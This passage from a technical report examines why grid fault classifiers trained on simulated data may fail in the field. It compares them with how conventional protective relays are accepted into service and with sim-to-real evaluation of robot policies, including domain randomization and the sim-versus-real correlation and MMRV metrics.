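| Fault windows missed (false-negative rate) | 0.399 | 0.318 |
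| F1 | 0.730 | 0.734 |

Moving the detector nearly quadrupled false positives but left F1 unchanged. About 680 of every 1,000 windows in the dataset contain a fault. Per 1,000 windows, the move adds about 80 false alarms and finds about 55 more fault windows, and the two changes cancel out in F1. In service, where faults are rare, the extra false alarms would far outnumber the extra faults found.

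Results varied widely around the average, depending on location. Detectors trained at the middle bus wrongly flagged 67% of fault-free windows at the end buses, while those trained at the end buses wrongly flagged 36% at the middle bus. Between relays at the same bus, the figure was only 9.6%. The team also measured how far apart the network's internal representations of two relays' signals were. Larger distances did not consistently mean more errors, so a designer could not have used them to identify which moves were unsafe.

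The detector was weak to begin with, missing 40% of fault windows even at its own relay. Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues present it as a controlled baseline, given raw signals without rescaling, and warn against generalizing the size of the effect. Its task also differs from that of most relays, which should trip only for faults in the section they protect.

### Moving a detector to another simulated grid

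*EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that covers four simulated grids at voltages from 20 to 345 kV. It has 24 tasks with fixed data splits and scoring rules, so that different teams can compare models directly. For the transfer tests, the researchers trained neural networks on many randomly generated grids at one voltage and tested them on a standard grid outside the training set.

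The main score for detection and classification is balanced accuracy, the average recall across labels. For detection, the labels are "fault active" and "no fault active" in a 50 ms window, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.50. The table shows results before any training on the new grid.

| Task | Measurements | Training grids → test grid | Result | Score without skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
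| Is a fault active? | One end of the faulted line | 345 kV → each of the three lower-voltage grids | about 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Is a fault active? | One end of the faulted line | 20 kV → 345 kV | about 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Is a fault active? | One or both ends | Other combinations | about 0.87 to 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Which type of fault? | Both ends | 345 kV → each of the three lower-voltage grids | 0.27 to 0.36 | 0.11 to 0.14 |
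| Where on the line? | One end | All combinations | average error of 27% to 34% of line length | error of 30% to 31% |

Fault detection therefore transferred well between some grids and not at all between others. Larger voltages and currents alone do not explain the failures, because the group rescaled every signal within each window. The group could not isolate the cause because the training sets differed in voltage, frequency and size all at once.

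Further training on simulated faults from the new grid raised balanced accuracy for detection to between 0.95 and 0.99, but models trained only on the new grid generally did just as well. The confidence intervals of the two approaches overlapped in 66 of 72 comparisons across the three tasks, so earlier training on other grids brought no consistent benefit once local data were available.

Oelhaf and colleagues also tested detectors on the same grid with different operating conditions and a different mix of faults. On the double-line grid, they had chosen a random forest to detect faults from one end of the line because it did best on validation data. Under the new conditions, its balanced accuracy fell to 0.499, while a conventional rule that compares the current with a fixed threshold scored 0.916 on the same windows. Failures of this kind occurred because the models flagged nearly every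 window as a fault. The DECODE project had a similar result with XGBoost, which was also chosen for its results on familiar data and failed on new data.

Unfamiliar data can also make a test easier, depending on what changes. On the same grid, the average error in locating faults from both ends of the line fell from 16.1% to 5.2% of the line's length under the new conditions, because the new test used only five fault positions and one operating state.

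### What the simulations leave out

None of the Erlangen tests measures how often a detector would trip for a harmless event. PROTECT-90 contains no such events. EvEMTBench simulates switching, but its fault-detection task excludes those episodes, as does the cross-relay study. A separate EvEMTBench task counts both faults and switching as events, so a model gets credit for responding to either. In the closest test, models use signals from the whole grid to identify the type of event from 23 labels. The selected models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.64 to 0.78, but this does not show how many of the errors were switching events mistaken for faults.

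The omission could matter a lot for the boosted-tree detector, the best of the three at the main budget. Its features include sudden changes between samples and high-frequency energy, which energizing a transformer or switching a line can also produce. Oelhaf and colleagues write that its behaviour during such events needs separate validation.

The simulated signals also bypass the instrument transformers, and Oelhaf and colleagues approximate the transformers' errors crudely. They imitated current-transformer saturation by clipping the tops and bottoms off the current waveform, but real saturation depends on the magnetic flux in the core and distorts the waveform unevenly. They leave a faithful model to future work.

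PROTECT-90 presents its assessment as support for a way of evaluating detectors, not as evidence that the detectors are ready for use. EvEMTBench states that it does not establish performance on field measurements or how often events occur in operation.

### Why a failure in simulation tells more than a success

Two simulated grids may differ in voltage, layout and loading, but they share the same circuit equations, ideal sensors and idealized short circuits. A real grid can differ from the training simulation in all of these ways, so there is little reason to expect a detector to work on a real grid if it fails on a simulated one where only the voltage or loading has changed.

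Passing a test on a different simulated grid is weaker evidence than failing one. A pass evidently rules out dependence on the details of a single simulated network. But a detector that tripped every time a transformer was energized, or missed faults whenever a current transformer saturated, could also pass, because the test includes neither situation. A test result should raise confidence only to the extent that a bad model would probably have failed. Adding more simulated grids of the same kind does not help, because they omit the same situations. The line-fault classifiers in the DECODE project did carry over to real recordings, but field records were needed to establish that.

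The cross-relay and cross-grid results mainly count against installing a detector in a new place without retraining it. They matter less if a utility trains each detector for a particular line, using a simulation of that line. But the random forest failed even on its own grid when conditions changed. A simulation will also never match its line exactly, so the designer still needs to know how much mismatch the detector can tolerate. Moving the detector to another relay is a crude test of this, and may be too harsh.

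A failure may also have an easily fixed cause, such as inputs that nobody rescaled. The failure still counts against the model as built, but the designer can change the model and test again. But if the designer does this often enough on the same simulated grids, the model will come to fit those grids too, and passing will mean even less.

### The French field recordings

The Erlangen group has also worked with real disturbances. The French operator RTE has published 12,053 recordings from its 90 kV network, each with three voltages and three currents over 3.28 seconds. The recordings have the same voltage level and sampling rate as PROTECT-90, but no labels for the disturbance's cause, location or starting time.

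Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues (2026) had no labels for training a classifier in the usual way, so *Fault Inception Detection in Real-World Disturbance Data for Power System Protection* presents a detector that needs no training. It treats the first 12 cycles of a recording as normal and compares later cycles with them, looking for higher current, lower voltage, imbalance between phases and distortion. Each sign adds to a score. For most detections the signs must persist over several cycles, and the detector can ignore a rise in current if the voltage stays normal, since the rise may only mean that more load has been connected. A faster path reacts to abrupt signs of a ground fault.

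The detector reported a fault in 5,959 of the recordings, or 49%. To check it, the group reviewed 300 recordings by eye and found 96.6% recall and 79.2% precision. These rates fit 141 correct detections, 5 missed faults, 37 false detections and 117 correct rejections. The group counted a detection as false if it was more than 40 ms from the fault's true start, so a few of the 37 may be real faults detected at the wrong time. But most were switching or other transient events that resembled faults, a kind of event that PROTECT-90 leaves out.

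The difference between the 79.2% and the near-perfect simulated scores can't be attributed to the simulation-to-field gap alone, because too much else differs. The French detector follows hand-written rules, while the PROTECT-90 detectors learned from simulated faults. It uses six signals from one place instead of 48 from eight, and it looks for the start of one fault in a whole recording instead of judging every 20 ms window. The French recordings were triggered by grid disturbances, so they contain far more confusing events than a random sample of normal operation would.

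The reference labels are also less reliable than a simulator's. The reviewers saw the detector's answer beside the waveforms, which may have influenced their judgement. The group chose many of the 300 recordings according to how the detector had responded to them, so the percentages do not estimate its error rate over the whole archive. Oelhaf and colleagues also do not describe using separate recordings to choose the detector's thresholds and weights.

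A direct test would be to train a detector on one relay's signals in PROTECT-90, then run it unchanged on French recordings that experts had labelled without seeing the detector's output. This is practical because the voltage levels and sampling rates match, but none of these studies did it.

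## How protective relays are accepted into service, with and without neural networks

Utilities also accept conventional relays largely on the basis of simulated faults. No utility short-circuits a 345 kV line at twenty places before it trusts a new relay, so it is partly a double standard to demand field records from a neural network. But engineers need to establish less through simulation for a conventional relay, and simulation is only one of several checks.

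### From the laboratory to the substation

A manufacturer begins with type tests, which examine a relay's design rather than each unit sold. Engineers simulate the voltages and currents of a fault, and amplifiers feed these waveforms to the relay in place of a real line's signals. They can also replay waveforms that fault recorders captured on real grids. In some test cases the relay must not trip, such as a fault beyond the section it protects or the surge from energizing a transformer. According to Hu and colleagues, the IEEE working group on machine learning in protection, conventional relay tests involve thousands of cases, and learned algorithms would need many more.

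The utility then carries out a setting study, which adapts the relay to its place in the grid. A distance relay, a common type on transmission lines, divides the measured voltage by the measured current to get an impedance. During a fault, this impedance is roughly proportional to the length of line between the relay and the fault:

distance to fault ≈ (voltage / current) / (line impedance per kilometre)

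On a 50 km line with 0.4 ohms per kilometre, the relay measures a fault at 30 km as 12 ohms and one at the far end as 20 ohms. An engineer might set the relay to trip without delay when it measures less than 16 ohms, which covers the first 80% of the line. The remaining 20% is a margin against tripping for faults on the next line, and a second, delayed setting covers it. The engineer then simulates faults on and around the line, in normal conditions and with one piece of equipment out of service, to check that the right relays trip in the right order.

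Commissioning checks that the installed equipment matches the design. Bauer's *FERC/ERO Protection System Commissioning Program Review Project* (2023), slides from a NERC workshop, divides it into eight parts. Technicians review the drawings, test the relay and its connections, and compare measured values with expected ones once the line carries load. This can catch mistakes that no fault simulation would include. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025), from the body that oversees grid reliability in part of the eastern United States, lists test switches left open, wiring errors and settings loaded into the wrong relay.

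Utilities do not always commission thoroughly. Staff at the US energy regulator, FERC, read a random sample of 96 reports of protection failures and judged that commissioning should have found the cause of 25. From this they estimated that better commissioning could have prevented 18% to 36% of all such failures, as Bauer reports. A later review of eight companies and one contractor found no commissioning programme as comprehensive as the IEEE's guide recommends.

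Once a relay is in service, its owner has to judge whether each operation was correct, because NERC collects the number of operations and a description of every misoperation. In the ReliabilityFirst region, a group of protection engineers reviews the reported misoperations every quarter. The records are still imperfect, since utilities often decline to correct a report or forget to update it after they find the cause.

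### How often conventional protection fails

A misoperation can be a missed or late trip for a fault inside the protected zone, a trip for a fault outside it (unless the relay was acting as backup), or a trip when there was no fault. The misoperation rate is the number of misoperations divided by the number of protection operations. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) gives the 2024 counts needed to calculate the rates.

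| Region | Operations | Misoperations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (Texas RE) | 2,460 | 106 | 4.3% |
| Southeast (SERC) | 5,703 | 250 | 4.4% |
| West (WECC) | 4,698 | 213 | 4.5% |
| Midwest (MRO) | 3,107 | 191 | 6.1% |
| Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic (ReliabilityFirst) | 1,843 | 134 | 7.3% |
| Northeast (NPCC) | 1,559 | 191 | 12.3% |
| All | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |

The overall rate was 7.8% in 2018, based on counts in Norris's *MIDAS Overview* (2023), from the same workshop, so protection has improved since then. NERC published its assessment of 2025 in June 2026, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). Regional figures for 2025 suggest no sharp change. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* puts the western rate at 4.3% for the last quarter of the year, and Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* projects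 a Midwest rate close to the previous year's.

The Northeast's high misoperation rate shows how much the rate depends on its denominator. In 2024 the region had fewer correct operations, probably in part because conditions were favourable, and this made the denominator smaller. About half of the region's misoperations happen without a fault, so they do not become rarer when there are fewer faults. Flooding and repeated failures of the same equipment also added misoperations that year, and one company had changed what it reports.

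Incorrect settings and relay failures are the two most common causes of misoperations across North America. In the West, incorrect settings caused 41% of misoperations in 2024 and relay failures 14%, according to WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025). ReliabilityFirst's *2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities* lists 133 misoperations, one fewer than NERC: 29 from relay failures, 23 from incorrect settings, 15 from errors staff left after working on the equipment, and 15 with no known cause. Incorrect settings also caused about a quarter of misoperations in the earlier data used in *NERC MISOPS*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study. NERC (2026) is preparing a more detailed analysis of these two causes, using 2025 data.

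Being right about 99% of simulated faults does not show that a classifier would outperform protection that misoperates once in every 18 operations, because many misoperations have nothing to do with the relay's decision rule. A learned classifier would depend on the same instrument transformers, wiring, batteries and communication links, and would also be affected by their failures. The main errors it might remove are incorrect settings, which caused misoperations equal to about 1.2% of operations in the ReliabilityFirst region and 1.9% in the West, but it would introduce mistakes of its own.

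Protective relays also spend nearly all their time monitoring a healthy grid. North America had about 30,000 transmission circuits and 5,800 large transformers in 2024. Even if every misoperation had involved one of these, each circuit or transformer would have averaged only one misoperation every 33 years. The detectors that Oelhaf and colleagues tested on PROTECT-90 each make a decision every 2.5 ms, or about 12.6 billion a year. The dataset's 9,022 one-second episodes add up to two and a half hours of operation, far too little to show whether a detector would run for decades without a false alarm.

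Hu and colleagues make a similar point less carefully, warning that a learned scheme with a 99.9% success rate would cause dozens of misoperations a day if utilities installed it across a major grid. Yet all the protection in NERC's 2024 count operated only about 53 times a day. If 0.1% of those operations had been wrong, there would have been about 19 misoperations that year instead of 1,085. The warning makes sense only if the 99.9% also covers the far more numerous occasions when a relay should do nothing. A success rate can be compared with existing protection only if its denominator is stated.

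### Where the objection holds and where it fails

Hu and colleagues point out that almost every relay is already a classifier. It computes a feature such as impedance and compares it with a threshold to decide whether there is a fault. Engineers choose the threshold using network models and experience, which is a kind of learning from past data.

Simulation errors therefore affect conventional relays too. ReliabilityFirst classifies failures caused by inaccurate modelling as "incorrect settings". Conventional failures can also be hard to explain, as the 15 misoperations without a known cause show. The false trip that started Chile's 2025 blackout also came from a conventional function that behaved unexpectedly.

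Engineers can predict how a modelling error will affect a distance relay's decision. If the line impedance in the setting study is 5% too high, the relay in the example reaches about 5% too far, which is well within its margin. Fault resistance, current from other lines and coupling between parallel lines also change the measured impedance, but engineers know how and can allow for each effect. For a neural network trained on the same faulty model, no comparable rule links the size of the modelling error to the size of the mistake. The random forest that Oelhaf and colleagues tested did no better than guessing when operating conditions changed, while a fixed current threshold still worked well.

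Failures of conventional relays are also easier to trace. Hu and colleagues describe a blackout in part of Colombia during which a relay on a 115 kV line failed to trip for a fault at the substation at the other end. The recorded impedances did not match the line length in the protection study, so the utility corrected the length to 6 km and ordered a new study. Hu and colleagues do not state that the wrong length alone caused the failure, but engineers could find the error from the records and correct it. The designer of a neural network could correct the same number and retrain the network, but retraining can change decisions that were correct before, so the designer would have to repeat the tests.

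The biggest difference is the service record. A service record builds up slowly on a single line. China's State Grid had around 2,000 faults in 2020 on about 620,000 km of high-voltage line, or one for every 310 km. At that rate, a typical 50 km line would have one about every six years. Experience with distance relays accumulates much faster, because thousands of them apply the same principle on different lines and their owners review the results. A classifier trained separately for each line does not benefit in the same way, because each version may have learned something different, so good service on one line is weaker evidence about the next.

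Conventional relays don't always have these advantages, and learned models can have them too. The DECODE project's line-fault classifier used only three voltage drops as inputs, so an engineer could plot its decision boundary and compare it with what physics predicts. In that respect, it is more like a conventional relay than a network that reads raw waveforms. A learned model that utilities install unchanged at many sites could also build up a shared service record. Conversely, a modern relay with dozens of interacting settings and custom logic can be hard to check. The case for requiring field evidence is strongest when a model's decisions are hard to explain and it has no service history, whether or not it is a neural network.

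Hu and colleagues reach a firmer conclusion. They write that physics-based relays fail "predictably" when they do fail, while learned methods tend to do badly on signals unlike their training data. They want learned methods evaluated on field data before practical use, even if the methods were also trained on field data.

### The secondary-arc neural network

According to Hu and colleagues, a commercial protection product already uses a neural network. The network helps decide whether a relay can safely reconnect a line after a fault, but it does not look for faults.

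Many faults between one phase and ground are temporary. To clear one, a relay can open only the faulted phase at both ends of the line, wait for the arc to go out, and reclose the phase. The wait, called the dead time, typically lasts less than a second. But the two healthy phases still feed a little current into the disconnected one through the capacitance between the conductors, which can sustain a weaker secondary arc. If the relay recloses while the arc is burning, the fault resumes and the relay must trip again without another attempt to reclose. A longer fixed dead time lowers this risk but keeps the phase out of service longer than necessary. In one of the working group's examples, detecting the end of the arc would have cut the dead time from 1.2 s to 0.5 s.

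The network takes the voltage waveform on the open phase as input and indicates whether the arc is still present. While the arc burns, its varying resistance distorts the waveform. Once the arc goes out, the voltage depends on the capacitance of the conductors and the distortion disappears. The version the working group illustrates has nine neurons in three layers, which is tiny by modern standards.

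Most of the training data came from simulations of secondary arcs under different conditions. The developers added a large number of real fault records from customers around the world, each with a signal marking when the arc was present. Otudi and colleagues found a similar mixture of simulated and real data useful for line faults, although their field records came from one grid instead of many.

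The published results are three fault records. In the first, the arc goes out about 300 ms after the phase opens, and the network detects the change quickly. In the second, the arc changes shape but burns throughout the dead time, and the output correctly stays steady. In the third, the arc goes out and then reignites. The network detects both changes, but its output is less stable after the second. Hu and colleagues chose these records to illustrate success. They give no error rate and do not say whether the records were also in the training data, so the results show that the method can work but do not measure how often it fails.

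The network's errors have limited consequences because it has no role in the decision to clear the original fault. If it wrongly indicates that the arc has gone out, the relay may reclose onto a fault, sending a second surge of fault current through the equipment before ordinary protection trips the line again. The grid then loses a line that a longer wait might have kept in service. If the network wrongly indicates an arc, the phase may stay open longer than necessary.

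The product also runs algorithms based on harmonics and on the voltage's phase angle, and combines their results with the network's using weights. Hu and colleagues argue that this minimizes the risk when the network misses an arc. The safeguard is only partial because the other algorithms also use the open-phase voltage, so a faulty voltage measurement could cause errors in all of them at once.

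The task is also much narrower than fault detection. The network makes a yes-or-no classification of one signal, for about a second, after another part of the relay has found a fault and opened the phase, so it never has to run through years of normal operation without a false alarm. Its use in a commercial product is good evidence that protection engineers will accept a neural network in a supporting role, but we can infer little from it about a classifier trained only on simulated faults that determines by itself when to trip a line.

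### Other uses outside the tripping decision

The working group's other existing application uses an algorithm to find settings for a conventional distance relay. It simulates faults around a line, scores each set of settings by whether the relay trips when it should, and improves the best sets over many generations. The score gives more weight to common faults than to rare ones, and the user can favour either dependability or security.

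The utility used this program for the Colombian line in its new study. The best settings scored 50.2%, compared with 27.8% for conventional ones. Engineers examined the best settings and found that they could make the relay trip immediately for certain faults at the far substation, outside the line it was supposed to protect. They kept the settings but added a 100 ms delay. The algorithm had relied entirely on simulation, but its output was a short list of numbers, so engineers could find and correct the flaw before the relay used the settings.

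In 1991, researchers working with New York State Electric & Gas trained a neural network to detect high-impedance faults (such as a live conductor lying on ice), which conventional relays handle badly. They used more than 300 sets of field recordings, some of them combined to create new cases. Hu and colleagues consider the project a success but report no rates of missed faults or false alarms. They list high-impedance fault detection as an emerging application more than thirty years after the project.

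### What the working group requires before field use

Hu and colleagues warn against using machine learning on unsuitable problems and against taking shortcuts in training and testing. They also ask why a model that uses the same signals as a failing relay should do better. They therefore first require a clear problem and an explanation of how the model would solve it. Before installation, they want a study of what would happen if the new system failed, a plan for training staff, and regular audits of the model's decisions.

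A utility should then install the model gradually, starting at places that are not critical to the grid, where a mistake does the least harm. It should review the results and correct the model before expanding. It should also keep comparing the model with a conventional method, continuously or at intervals, to build up the service record that a new model lacks.

The group also requires tests of the main risk scenarios, and at least two critical scenarios must use real data. Two is very few for a model that can trip a line. One test for a missed fault and one for a false trip would meet the minimum but leave out transformer energization, current-transformer saturation and most fault types. The group says complex applications may need many more scenarios, but it does not specify how many or set a maximum rate of missed or false trips.

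The last requirement is a backup plan wherever a failure could endanger the grid. The group's examples are duplicate computers, networks and sensors, and a means of restoring the system. These protect against broken hardware but not against a flaw in the model, since two copies of the same model make the same mistake. The report notes elsewhere that redundancy cannot improve software reliability if the components are identical. A conventional relay alongside the model would be a better backup, provided that the scheme specifies which one prevails when they disagree. If either can trip the line, the scheme misses fewer faults but adds the model's false trips to the relay's. If both must agree, false trips become rarer, but either one can block a necessary trip.

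These criteria date from 2023. The IEEE committee has since authorized the working group to prepare an updated report over the following three to four years, according to a summary by Hu and colleagues.

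## Robots trained and evaluated in simulation

Roboticists also train models in simulation, but they can find out much sooner than designers of grid fault classifiers whether their models work in the real world. Their model is usually a policy, a program that turns camera images and other sensor readings into the robot's next movement, and they can run it on a real robot within days and count its failures. In recent years they have also tested whether a simulator can replace some of those real runs. This works only if the policies that score best in simulation also do best on the robot. Designers of fault classifiers have to assume the same about their classifiers when they have no field records.

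### Where the reality gap comes from

Roboticists often use "reality gap" for two things that Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, keep apart. They reserve the term for the differences between the simulated and the real environment. The resulting difference in a policy's score is the performance gap:

performance gap = |score in simulation − score in reality|

Robots trained in simulation face a counterpart of the simulation-to-field gap. No simulator copies reality exactly, but the performance gap can still be small if the robot's policy tolerates the differences.

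The survey traces the reality gap to dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design. Dynamics is how the robot and the objects around it move. Simulators usually treat objects as rigid and simplify the contact between them, but real materials deform, stick and slip, so a grasp that holds in simulation may fail on the robot. Friction and mass are hard to measure, and friction changes as parts wear. Numerical error also contributes to the gap in dynamics. The simulator advances time in small steps, and the small error from each step can build up over a long task. Shorter steps reduce the error but take more computing time.

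Many simulators model a sensor by adding random noise of a fixed size to a perfect measurement, but a real depth camera is less accurate at long range and loses data at the edges of objects. A simulated motor typically delivers the commanded torque immediately, while a real one lags and does not respond to very small commands. The manufacturer's firmware may also filter commands in ways that users cannot inspect.

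System design covers factors outside the policy, such as communication delays and safety stops that the simulator leaves out. It also includes information that only a simulator can provide, such as the exact moment of a collision or, for the one-cycle fault classifier, the exact moment of a fault.

### How developers narrow the gap

Domain randomization, which PROTECT-90 uses to vary line lengths and fault resistances, changes a simulator's errors from run to run but leaves it inaccurate. For a robot, the program draws new values for uncertain properties such as friction, mass and lighting at the start of every simulated attempt. A policy that works at only one level of friction fails most of its attempts, so training favours behaviour that works across the range. A policy with memory can also infer roughly which values apply from the first few seconds of an attempt, and adjust. Training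 takes longer, and the method covers only the properties the developer chose to vary.

System identification reduces the error directly by fitting the simulator to real measurements. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) did this for a robot arm in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. They replayed the real arm's recorded commands in the simulator and measured how far the simulated arm strayed from the real path. A search program then adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints to minimize the difference. Before the adjustment, the simulated arm missed a can that the real arm had picked up with the same commands. If the simulator's equations are wrong, for instance because they treat a soft object as rigid, no choice of parameters will fix them, but developers can train a second model to predict and correct the remaining error.

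A third remedy is to train on simulated and real data together, as Otudi and colleagues did with line faults. Aljalbout and colleagues cite several projects in which this helped robots that handle objects by sight. In one variant, the training program penalizes simulated experience that doesn't match the real robot's behaviour.

These remedies work best in combination. The survey's general recipe is to improve the simulator, train a policy that tolerates the remaining errors, test it on the robot, adjust the simulator to match the results and train again. This requires repeated trials on the real robot.

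### OpenAI's robot hand

The AI company OpenAI ran the best-known early test of domain randomization on a difficult task, using a five-fingered robot hand. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a policy entirely in simulation to turn a block in the hand. Each time the block reached its target orientation, the policy received a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets in a row.

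The team varied friction by up to 30% either way and the masses of the block and the hand's parts by up to 50%. It also added noise to the measurements and crude versions of effects that the simulator lacked, such as delays, slack in the joints and small random pushes. With these variations, the policy reached a median of 50 rotations, the maximum, in simulation. On the real hand the median was 13, and the ten trials ranged from 1 to 50.

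The team then left out parts of the randomization and tested each resulting policy ten times on the real hand.

| Randomization during training | Median rotations on the real hand | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 18.8 |
| All except measurement noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| All except physical properties | 2 | 3.5 |
| All except added effects (delays, slack, pushes) | 2 | 3.5 |
| None | 0 | 1.1 |

Andrychowicz and colleagues report that training without randomization took about 3 years of simulated practice to reach a performance that took about 100 years with it, though they do not tabulate a simulated score for the unrandomized policy. Two policies could therefore do equally well in the simulators they had trained in, even though only one worked on the real hand. The kind of held-out score most fault classifiers have would not have shown this difference.

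Memory also made a large difference. A policy without memory achieved a median of only 3.5 rotations on the real hand, even with full randomization. After the full policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, its memory was enough to predict correctly in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average. A fault classifier that receives a single 20 ms window cannot adapt to its line in a comparable way.

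Some of the success came from using less of the hand's hardware. The team withheld the hand's touch sensors from the policy because their readings also depend on temperature and air pressure and would have been hard to simulate. Locking one wrist joint raised the median on the real hand from 13 to 28.5, although the simulated score barely changed. The failures reflect the limits of randomization. Blocks caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand did not have, and the policy failed with a sphere after a few rotations, perhaps because the team had not varied the settings that govern rolling.

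Since the block-turning work, simulation-trained policies have controlled four-legged robots on rough ground and beaten human champions at drone racing, according to Aljalbout and colleagues. A later method widens the randomization ranges automatically as the policy improves. The walking and racing projects also fitted their simulators to real measurements, so randomization alone does not explain their success. Tasks that depend on contact, deformation or realistic images remain difficult.

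### A simulator that let robots slide along walls

The hand experiments measured how much performance dropped from simulation to reality. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) asked whether policies rank in the same order in both. They trained nine navigation policies in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces. Each policy had to drive a small wheeled robot to a given point and stop within 20 cm of it.

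The team arranged cardboard obstacles in a laboratory in three different ways, scanned each arrangement with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into the simulator. The team could then run the same policy from the same starting point in the real room and in the simulated copy. Each policy drove five routes three times in each arrangement. That made 405 real runs, which took 40.5 hours, and 405 simulated runs.

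With the settings of a 2019 simulation contest, almost every policy reached its goal nearly every time in simulation, but success rates in the real room varied widely. The correlation between the simulated and real success rates was 0.18, so the simulated rate was almost no use for choosing a policy. A second score, which also rewards short routes, had a correlation of 0.603, but 9 of the 36 pairs of policies still changed order between simulation and reality.

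One cause was that the simulator borrowed a convenience from video games, letting the robot slide along a wall it hit instead of stopping. The simulator also measured each movement as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line passed through an obstacle. Policies learned to use this to cut corners, and their measured routes could be shorter than the shortest real one. This failed on the real robot, which stops when it touches something.

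Kadian and colleagues then optimized the simulator's settings by trying sliding on and off with each of eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The combination with the highest correlation had no sliding and no movement error. It raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for the route score, and reduced the number of reversed pairs from 9 to 5.

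The improvement is probably real, because a simulated robot that slides through corners is plainly unrealistic. Its size is less certain. The team chose the settings and calculated the new correlations on the same nine policies, so part of the gain may not carry over to other policies. With only nine policies, a measured correlation of 0.844 is also compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.97, under the usual statistical assumptions. The best setting had no movement error, which is odd because real robots never move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of these errors may not match reality.

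The result also depended on scan quality. Deleting 5% of the small triangles that make up the scanned surfaces cut the correlation by 23%.

### Two measures of rank agreement

Kadian and colleagues used the ordinary Pearson correlation, which they call the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient. If xᵢ is the simulated score of policy i, yᵢ its real score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

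A value of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship.

Li and colleagues point out two weaknesses. The coefficient penalizes a simulator that ranks every policy correctly if the relationship is curved. It also takes no account of how much the policies differ in reality, so when they are nearly equal, a little noise in the real trials can change it drastically. They therefore added the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

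MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j)

V(i, j) is the difference between the real scores of policies i and j if the simulator puts them in the wrong order, and zero otherwise. The measure is the average of each policy's largest V(i, j) over all N policies, so a perfect score is zero.

An invented example with four models shows how the two work.

| Model | Simulated success | Real success | Worst rank violation |
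|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The average scores are 0.60 in simulation and 0.50 in reality. The products of the deviations add up to 0.16, and the squared deviations add up to 0.20 on each side, so r = 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.80. The simulator misorders only C and D, whose real scores differ by 0.20, so the MMRV is (0 + 0 + 0.20 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.10. A designer who trusted the simulator would choose C, which succeeds 20 percentage points less often than D in reality.

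If the real scores were instead 0.77, 0.78, 0.79 and 0.80, the correlation would still be 0.80, but the MMRV would be only 0.005, because choosing the wrong model would lower the real score by one percentage point.

The MMRV calculated from the average route scores that Kadian and colleagues published falls from about 0.11 to about 0.04 after tuning. Across the DECODE project's three frequency-event models, r is about −1.0 and the MMRV is about 0.43 on the US recordings.

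Neither measure depends on the overall level of the simulated scores, so r and the MMRV would stay the same if every simulated score in the table were 0.30 lower. That is acceptable for choosing between models, which is what Li and colleagues want, and they state that they don't intend simulation to replace real evaluation. A utility deciding whether to let a classifier trip a line would need the actual rates of missed and false trips, which even a perfect ranking does not supply.

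### Simulated tests of general-purpose robots

The question has become more pressing with policies that can follow many instructions, because testing them on every task takes many real trials. Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes that copy two common laboratory set-ups. They pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and matched the colours and textures of the objects and the robot. On three kinds of task, with 189 planned real trials per policy, the correlation for six policies averaged 0.924 and the MMRV 0.056.

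The usual shortcut, measuring how closely each policy reproduced recorded actions that it had not trained on, did much worse, with a correlation of 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375. Averaging over randomly varied scenes gave a correlation of 0.778 and an MMRV of 0.143, which was also worse than copying the real scene closely. On the drawer tasks, matching the textures without the real background increased the average difference between simulated and real success from 27 to 33 percentage points, but combining all the matching steps reduced it to 14.

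SIMPLER also predicted a weakness before anyone had tested for it on a real robot. In simulation, the Octo-Base policy was very sensitive to the colour of the robot arm, and the RT-1-X policy was less so. Li and colleagues then wrapped the real arm in gift paper and found the same difference.

A simulator that predicts real performance well for one set of policies may not do so for the next. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *PolaRiS* that SIMPLER's results correlate poorly with real ones for more recent policies. SIMPLER's background photographs also require a fixed camera, whereas most newer policies use one mounted on the robot's wrist. Their own system reconstructs a scene in 3D from a few minutes of video and combines it with a physics simulator. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.9 with real results across several scenes, and a correlation of 0.98 with scores from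 RoboArena, a large real-world benchmark. To get the best agreement, they first fine-tune each policy briefly on simulated demonstrations from other scenes, so if the robot then runs the original policy, the simulated score is for a slightly different one.

Other teams replace the physics simulator with a world model, a neural network that generates the video a robot's cameras would record if it made given movements. Google DeepMind's robotics team adapted its video generator Veo for this purpose. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compares the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks. The world model ranked the versions well but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. The team also changed the background, added distracting toys or introduced unfamiliar objects. For the strongest policy,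 the model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce performance the most.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the closest agreement, for six policies with 90 sessions each. The world model received the sequence of movements from each session, so the policy apparently did not have to react to the generated video. That makes the test easier than one in which each predicted image affects the next movement. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports results from 20 runs of each policy on the robot and 50 in the world model.

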